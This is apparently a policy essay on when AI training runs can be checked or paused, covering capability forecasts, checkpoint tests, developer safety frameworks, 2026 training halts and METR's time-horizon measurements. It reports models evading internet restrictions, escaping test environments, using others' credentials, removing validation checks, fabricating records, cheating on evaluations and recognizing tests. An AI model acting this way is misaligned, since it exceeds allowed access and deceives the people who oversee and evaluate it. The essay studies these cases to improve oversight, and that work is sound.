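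The best recent result that applies before a training run starts comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI's method avoided this problem, while *Hinted Scaling Laws* addresses it by giving the small models help. The help can be the first part of a worked solution, a full solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on each token of the answer. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, and adding help has much the same effect as using a bigger model. The paper fits one formula to scores at all levels of help, then uses it to predict how a large model will score with none.

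On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Delphi model trained with 10^23 FLOP scored 25.9%. Using hints, Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted this score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP still left it 12 points too low. Across GSM8K, two harder tests and several families of models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

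This is a large improvement, but regulators should be careful about what they conclude from it. The large models already existed, and the experimenters left their scores out of the fit. The largest Delphi run used less than 0.5% of the compute estimated for GPT-4. The experimenters also excluded cases where every model in a family scored zero.

The hints require a worked solution or a stronger model. Experts could write worked solutions for a hazard they understand, such as a known type of cyberattack, but not for an unsolved mathematical problem or a danger that nobody has thought of.

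Some other recent methods work only after a training run has begun, so they can't help someone decide whether to let it start. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's scores on 66 tasks by extending its scores from earlier in training, with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses a precursor inside the model to forecast when a narrow copying mechanism will appear.

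### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pre-training progress. The record gives log-perplexity, another name for loss, on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The table converts each value into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

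| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A more recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
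| Expected in future | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

These values are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text.

OpenAI was looking for this ability and had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the results came, but it still could not say when the ability would arrive. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the new abilities would appear at these values. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Ganguli and colleagues wrote something similar in 2022. OpenAI had become much better at lowering the loss since then, but it still could not translate a future loss into a list of abilities.

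Even a good forecast of the loss might be too imprecise to predict a model's capabilities. Models with a loss of 0.80 have strong new abilities, while one with a loss of 0.76 does original mathematics. The best method in *Meta Models* had an error of 0.032 on its largest run, which would cover most of that difference if errors on code are of similar size.

Pachocki acknowledges four limits of perplexity as a measure of capability. Developers use different test sets and training data, which makes comparison difficult. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out gains made after pre-training, such as those from step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, and as models approach it, smaller reductions will accompany larger gains in ability. The correction to Hoffmann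 and colleagues' constants shows how easily researchers can misjudge such a minimum, even with data from hundreds of training runs.

Outsiders have raised further objections. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since most things about the models were improving at the same time. He also points out that the series is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came mostly from later training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

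OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model will score about 0.89 instead of 0.80, because the same total loss is averaged over fewer tokens. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Some of these measurement problems can be fixed. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text when developers use different tokenizers. Better measurement would make the series of losses more useful for comparing models, but it would not show which abilities a model will have at the next loss value.

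### What a check before pre-training can use

Developers can know somewhat more about a model before it exists than the hypothesis of very low knowledge suggests. A developer that has trained small models with the same recipe can forecast a larger model's loss well, and may be able to forecast its scores on particular tests to within several points. A regulator could require the developer to register these forecasts, with margins of error, before the training run and compare them with the finished model's results. In 2023 OpenAI said that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. A public record of how accurate past forecasts were would show how much to trust later ones.

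A capability forecast is more useful for warning of danger than for establishing safety. If a developer predicts that its model will pass a test of dangerous cyber skills, that is a strong reason to require better security before the run starts. A prediction that the model will fail is much weaker evidence of safety, because the trend may break, the test may not cover the relevant danger, and better prompting can raise the score afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A forecast that assumed the earlier prompts would have been too low, however well it fitted the data.

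The forecast loss can also show whether a planned model would go beyond existing experience. Suppose the best model so far is at 0.76 on OpenAI's scale. If a developer plans a run that should reach 0.82, officials can look at what models near that value have done, allowing for differences in later training. If the plan is to reach 0.70, no such models exist, and on present evidence nobody can list what the new one will be able to do. An official could reasonably let that run begin on condition that the developer pauses to test the model along the way, but could not approve the finished model in advance.

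## Can a training run be delayed or halted partway, and on what evidence?

Stopping a training run partway is technically easy. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands, so that a broken machine doesn't ruin weeks of work. After a deliberate halt, the developer can resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. During the halt, the chips can run experiments or serve customers. Deciding when to stop is harder, because a half-trained model is a poor guide to the finished one.

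### Testing an unfinished model

Testers can load a checkpoint on separate machines and test it while the main run goes on. During pre-training the model can only continue text, so testers usually show it a few solved examples before each question, or have it choose among fixed answers. The scores tend to understate what the finished model will do.

A checkpoint from day 36 of a 90-day run is a worse model than the same developer would have produced by planning a 36-day run, partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the model's weights. Developers usually keep the rate high for most of pre-training, so that the model learns quickly, and lower it towards the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting their best values. As it falls, they settle and the loss drops noticeably. The day-36 checkpoint is taken before this drop. Hoffmann and colleagues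 pointed out in 2022 that earlier research on scaling had measured losses partway through long runs and so underestimated how well models do with less data.

The checkpoint has also had no post-training. It may contain the knowledge needed to attack a computer network and still fail at the task, because nobody has yet trained it to use tools, recover from mistakes or work towards a goal for hours. Testers will rarely have had time for full elicitation, which means trying different prompts and tools and allowing repeated attempts to bring out everything a model can do. This can take weeks, and few teams would test for that long on a model that further training will have changed by the time they finish.

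While the original run continues, a developer can partly correct for this by taking a copy of the model, lowering its learning rate over a short extra stretch of training, adding a brief round of post-training and testing the result. Suppose the extra stretch takes 10% of the computation the run has used so far. Doing this on days 18, 36 and 72 of a 90-day run would take the equivalent of 12.6 days on the full set of chips, or 14% of the run, before counting the post-training. That is a lot of computation, though it's comparable to the 20% that OpenAI's monitoring adds to the computation it covers.

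A checkpoint that has had as much training as the previous model will still look worse than that model's released version, which has also had post-training. If the developer has kept the previous model's checkpoints, it can test one from the same point in training and measure how much that model improved by release. Adding that gain to the new checkpoint's scores gives a rough estimate of the new model's scores at release. The estimate will be too low if post-training has improved since the previous model.

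If a checkpoint already shows a dangerous ability, the developer has good reason to act at once, because the finished model will probably be at least as capable. Not finding the ability is reassuring only if the developer has allowed for how much more capable the model could become during the rest of its development.

### If-then commitments

A test result is of little use as a check unless someone has decided beforehand what to do if it is bad. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on if-then commitments, which are promises of this kind. A developer promises to have particular safeguards ready if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, called a tripwire. The developer also promises to delay deployment or development, if needed, until those safeguards are ready.

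In the primer's main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer may offer a model with this ability only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

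The storage condition means the commitment also applies during training, because a thief could steal a checkpoint as easily as a finished model. The primer concludes that developers would probably have to pause once they saw warning signs that a model was approaching the tripwire. It also points out that people can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on how soon models will become dangerous. Someone who thinks the tripwire is decades away should expect the commitment to restrict developers little until then.

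The first edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in 2023, graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. According to the Carnegie primer, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. On paper, a critical score could therefore stop development.

### Testing by growth in compute

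Developers also had to decide how often to test. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, called for them at every fourfold increase. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the computation, each FLOP used with it counts as three.

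The table considers a hypothetical 90-day run that proceeds at constant speed and ends with ten times its predecessor's training compute. It shows when the run would reach each multiple if it used the predecessor's methods, and when it would do so with methods three times as efficient.

| Effective compute relative to predecessor | Same methods | Methods 3× as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | day 9 | day 3 |
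| 2× | day 18 | day 6 |
| 4× | day 36 | day 12 |
| 8× | day 72 | day 24 |
| 16× | not reached | day 48 |
| Total at day 90 | 10× | 30× |

If methods had stayed the same, OpenAI's rule would have required tests on days 18, 36 and 72. Anthropic's compute trigger would have required only one, on day 36, and the run's total compute would still have grown by a factor of 2.5 after that. A developer relying on that single test would have to set its warning level low enough to allow for both the remaining growth and the post-training the model had not yet received.

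Testing also takes time. If tests that begin on day 36 take two weeks and training continues, the results arrive on day 50, when the run has reached about 5.6× its predecessor. With the more efficient methods, the test at 4× begins on day 12 and the results arrive on day 26, after the run has passed 8×. The developer must then pause for each test, use quicker and shallower tests, or accept that its evidence will always be out of date.

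The timetable also depends on how much the methods have improved since the last model, which is hard to measure. A developer that underestimates the improvement will test too late. The rule is also a poor guide to when to test during post-training, because it counts compute, and a modest amount of extra compute at that stage can change what a model can do. Anthropic's first policy partly addressed this by also requiring tests every three months, to catch gains from further training and better tools.

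Both companies later changed their rules. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to pause. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses legal compute thresholds but notes that the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on them.

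OpenAI has since required teams to supply stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's November 2026 policy statement uses "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. OpenAI accepts that this requirement will slow its releases.

All these rules are voluntary, and a company can loosen them as its models approach the thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next danger level, along with tests for its warning signs, before training models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards for the third level of its scale, though it had described the fourth only in general terms and without the detailed warning-sign tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy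 outdated and referred to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but the original promise had an advantage because a company that chooses its tests before a run doesn't yet know which ones its model would fail.

### The stops of 2026

Developers delayed or halted training several times in 2026, so it is possible to see what evidence they acted on.

| When | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
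|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's RL training of models meant for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and early evidence of critical cyber capability |
| Until August 28 | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Start of the hold not public | The same |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got around its internet restrictions |
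| November to January | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The July breach of Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing, not from a customer's use of a product, so a check on release would not have prevented it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, traces the problem to models that learned to exploit their training environment about two months before OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. If so, examining the models' behavior more closely during that training might have caught the problem before it affected another company.

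OpenAI first shut down much of the activity in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet from research machines. It then reviewed this work piece by piece before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security. On August 7 it also concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The RL pause gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments and have its own testers attack them. Smaller runs continued, and OpenAI used them to collect evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards before restarting the largest run on August 28, as it reported in its September post *Path to Astra*.

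The hold on the largest run comes closest to a precautionary check, because OpenAI withheld permission until it had more evidence. It was not a full one, because the company did not say publicly what evidence would be enough.

The September halt began with a single run, in which the model used its unauthorised internet access to send questions to an outside chatbot. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site, says OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

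OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model was able to reach the internet. OpenAI then extended the halt to its other most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done further testing. This was a sensible use of a safety case because, although little harm seems to have come from the 19 or so questions that got through, the incident disproved an assumption on which other runs might also depend.

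Anthropic's main pause was a delay to the start of pre-training, from November to January. Its chief executive announced the delay on November 30 in an essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued.

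The company had already told investors about a delay in October. The risk section of its filing for a stock market listing said it had put off pre-training a new base model to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, treats the filing and the essay as describing the same delay, which is probably right. The filing gave its length as "more than a month", while the essay gave it as six weeks or longer and cited alignment as a reason alongside security.

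Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments after incidents involving its models. NDTV reports that four of them got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error left the tests connected to the internet.

### What the stops cost

OpenAI said its stricter security required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. In August, many training and evaluation jobs had to wait for staff to move them to upgraded systems. In September, OpenAI abandoned the run in which the incident occurred, although the reward signal had correctly penalised the behavior. Qianlong reports that OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment measures, and that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers continued as normal during the halt.

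Neither company has published the cost in dollars. As a rough estimate, a developer that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would waste about $67 million if it left them completely idle for two weeks, and about $200 million if it did so for six. Those are upper limits for a cluster of that size and price, since the developer can usually put the chips to other work.

The greater harm from a pause may be losing ground to competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In its filing, Anthropic also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

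Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock because it was joining a set of global indexes at the close of trading. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, though it makes a severe market penalty unlikely.

A delay before pre-training is easier to reverse than an interruption once work is under way, provided that the developer already has a good reason to delay. Anthropic had no half-finished run to abandon and could keep selling its existing models, while OpenAI had to interrupt work in progress and discard some of it.

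### What counted as evidence

No developer is known to have stopped a training run because a capability forecast or a scheduled checkpoint test indicated that a dangerous ability was coming. OpenAI's August finding about Astra is the closest case, but it concerned an existing model and came weeks after the breach. The public record may be misleading, though, because companies tend to disclose a stop when they have an incident to explain or investors to inform. A developer that quietly changed its plans after a worrying forecast might leave no trace.

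This is partly because the stages carry different risks. During pre-training, a model predicts text and takes no actions, so it has little opportunity to cause an incident. The main danger is that someone steals it. During RL and cybersecurity tests, the model runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage while the developer is still finding out what it is capable of. Tests scheduled by growth in compute would be a poor defence against such damage. Continuous monitoring and a working stop command are better suited, as OpenAI's two and a half hours of confusion showed.

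Anthropic's delay suggests that some precautions don't require a detailed forecast. If a developer expects its next model to be more capable overall, it can conclude that the weights will be more worth stealing and require better security before the run begins. It can't infer from that expectation how well the model will behave, so the alignment part of Anthropic's reason for the delay is harder to turn into a condition for starting.

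Anthropic hasn't said publicly what would satisfy such a condition. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, as quoted in Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Anthropic will judge its own progress, and outsiders cannot readily verify even the original start date. A precautionary check would need a standard written down in advance, such as requiring that an independent team has tried and failed to breach the protections against theft.

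Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That would be an if-then commitment with legal force. To apply it during training, a regulator would need to tell when an unfinished model had passed a threshold, and checkpoint tests can miss this for the same reasons that they understate the finished model's capabilities.

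## How much more is known once a model is finished?

Testers of a finished model no longer have to guess how much further training will improve it. They can also give it the tools customers will have and set it whole tasks, neither of which works well with a half-trained model. Tests at this stage reveal a great deal about whether the model can perform a particular task, but much less about the most it could do or how it will behave in untested conditions.

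### What a test can establish

If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks like that one, and no later result will overturn this. If it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with their prompts, their tools and the attempts they allowed. Someone else might get it to succeed, perhaps by using more computation on each attempt. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability. A developer who also treats it as an upper bound has to argue that nobody else will get more out of the model than the developer's testers did.

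The lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR's programming tasks differ from real work, most of which METR acknowledges. Software scores the answers, no other agents interfere, and few mistakes have serious consequences. A real intruder faces defenders, and one mistake can end the attack. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's results imply. A score can therefore overstate what a model usually achieves in practice, even when a skilled user could get more from the model than the score suggests.

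A model's tendencies are harder to test than its abilities, because a single success proves that it can do something, but even a thousand good answers don't prove that it reliably behaves well. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of tasks, 1,000 independent trials will still show no misbehavior about one time in twenty. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents. Even this calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use.

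Developers are more likely to find a model's faults if they search for them deliberately. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computation to search for a model's failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Findings like these are strong evidence of a fault, but how reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how thorough the search was.

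### When the test is too easy

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Estimating h requires both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. Once the model solves many of the longest tasks, few remain that it usually fails, so h becomes hard to estimate.

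METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which treats the model as though it could not have done the task honestly. Marking them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

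The table compares the three results with METR's estimates for two earlier models.

| Model and scoring | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25–5.8 hours | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | about 880 |
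| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given | – |

METR called none of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both. If a regulator required special safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring but covered under the other two. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty, but a margin wide enough to include Sol would also include much weaker models.

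METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. So even with a finished model to test, the evaluators relied partly on extrapolation, as forecasters do before training starts.

Sol's cheating made a wider problem worse, because some tests were already too easy to show the limits of the strongest models. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested OpenAI's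 model without letting it write out its reasoning, Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and the resulting estimate of its time horizon ranged from 8 minutes to an hour.

A finished model's measured ability can also change without any change to the model. In January 2026 METR re-measured older models with a new set of tasks and new testing software. Its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could put individual horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator deciding about one model has to rely on its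 individual horizon, which is less reliable than the trend.

Even a correct time horizon can be misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI models. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

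Evaluators can write harder tests. In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work required judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Both additions slow testing, because someone has to spend 200 hours on a 200-hour task to time it, and people have to assess work that software can't score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their account of the update.

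### Evidence that arrives after the next model

Some risks depend on what people can do with a model's help, and the best way to measure that is to watch people try. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups in a Massachusetts laboratory. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous requests switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

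The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

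This trial is far better evidence about novices than a written biology test, on which models already outperformed experts, but it doesn't settle whether the models were safe. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since users with more skill or better tools might do more with the same models.

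The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and the paper came out on February 18, 2026, almost 34 weeks after the first session. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 six weeks in and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the month of publication, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was double that of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier. A developer that repeated the trial before each release would have to hold every model for eight weeks of laboratory work, plus the time to recruit participants and analyze the results. A larger trial would detect smaller effects, but it wouldn't shorten the laboratory work.

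Studying a developer closely also takes a long time. Anthropic had promised extra precautions once its models sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company's August 2026 risk report concluded that the models had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data, and its best estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two of those models were completed between August and October, during METR's work. The investigation cast doubt on the company's August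 conclusion, but only after Anthropic had trained more capable models.

### Models that recognize tests

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some behave differently as a result. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) treats this as a limit on OpenAI's own tests. Infobae's account of that post adds that each generation detects tests better than the last, so a model can recognize a test that seemed realistic to its predecessor. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same ability in models from two Chinese developers.

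The distortion can make a model look better or worse than it is. In an OpenAI study, six models did worse on a safety test than in comparable real use, apparently because many of them misjudged what the test was measuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found tentatively that a new Anthropic model cheated less when its instructions mentioned a test. So evaluators can't correct a model's score just by knowing that it recognizes tests. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic measures how often this awareness influences its models' choices but says little about how much it changes their behavior.

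Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognize the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident that a model is safe, and a safe model always passes. If an unsafe model would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence to about 98%. If unsafe models have learned to recognize the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 92%.

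Sol's faults were fairly obvious, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to hide them. It added that tests before release cannot settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems. Outsiders are starting to get some of that access. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviors such as deception.

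### What a safety case adds

Test results alone don't show that a model is safe enough to release. A safety case is meant to supply the missing reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it isn't, the same burden of proof as in a precautionary check.

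One illustrative safety case aims to show that the yearly probability of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. Experience alone could not show this, since 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. The example instead uses an "inability argument", which claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. The safety case allows for a year of expected capability gains from better prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new one once the gains exceed that allowance.

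An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but tests supply a lower bound. The argument works well for a model that fails easy versions of a dangerous task despite a serious effort to help it succeed. It is weak for a model like Sol, whose limit the testers couldn't find. When a model clearly has a dangerous ability, the developer must argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use the ability. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. Since models have learned to recognize tests, it has become harder to support the argument that a model won't use a dangerous ability.

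Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize the way AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries develop them from the start of a system's design until its retirement. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue at the point of deployment that they looked for faults and found none. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash when tested. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that approves a decision already made.

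Their criticism is persuasive because testing can't replace the evidence they want. A developer that removed hazardous biology from the training data, for instance, has a reason to expect that the model doesn't know it, regardless of how the model behaves in a test. The developer has to collect that evidence during training. They also object to separate cases for separate stages, but a single document, updated throughout development and reviewed at each check, would largely meet this objection.

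Safety cases are useful in practice when something goes wrong, as in OpenAI's September halt, because they record the developer's assumptions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Whether knowledge keeps rising

Evaluators learn more at every stage about abilities they can specify and score, such as exploiting a known kind of software flaw, and by the end their knowledge is far better than any forecast. They also learn more about the upper limit of a model's abilities until the available tests become too easy for it, and then they need harder tests to learn more. They may learn hardly anything between the end of training and release about how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, because a good trial takes longer than most developers wait before release.

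Knowledge of a model's tendencies may fall during development. A late version may recognize tests that an earlier version took for real work, which would make the same good behavior weaker evidence. Knowledge doesn't have to fall, because audits and monitoring of internal use add information that a fixed test can't. But the entry of "high" for the testing stage is right only for the first kind of knowledge. A developer that postpones every check until the model is finished learns much more about the risk of cyberattacks by waiting than about the risk of biological weapons or concealed misbehavior.

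## What happens to early checks when capability is added after pre-training?

A check on pre-training works best if pre-training largely determines what the finished system can do. This was a poor assumption at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025, when its finished systems became far more capable even though its pre-trained models seem to have improved little at predicting text. Most of the gain in capability came from reinforcement learning and from using more computation to answer each question.

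### How a model improves without new pre-training

RL starts from a model that already succeeds at a task occasionally. Suppose a pre-trained model solves one kind of programming problem in 2 of every 100 attempts. The training software gives it thousands of such problems, runs each program to see whether it works, and adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model might solve 60 in 100. It's no larger than before, and nobody had to write out the solutions.

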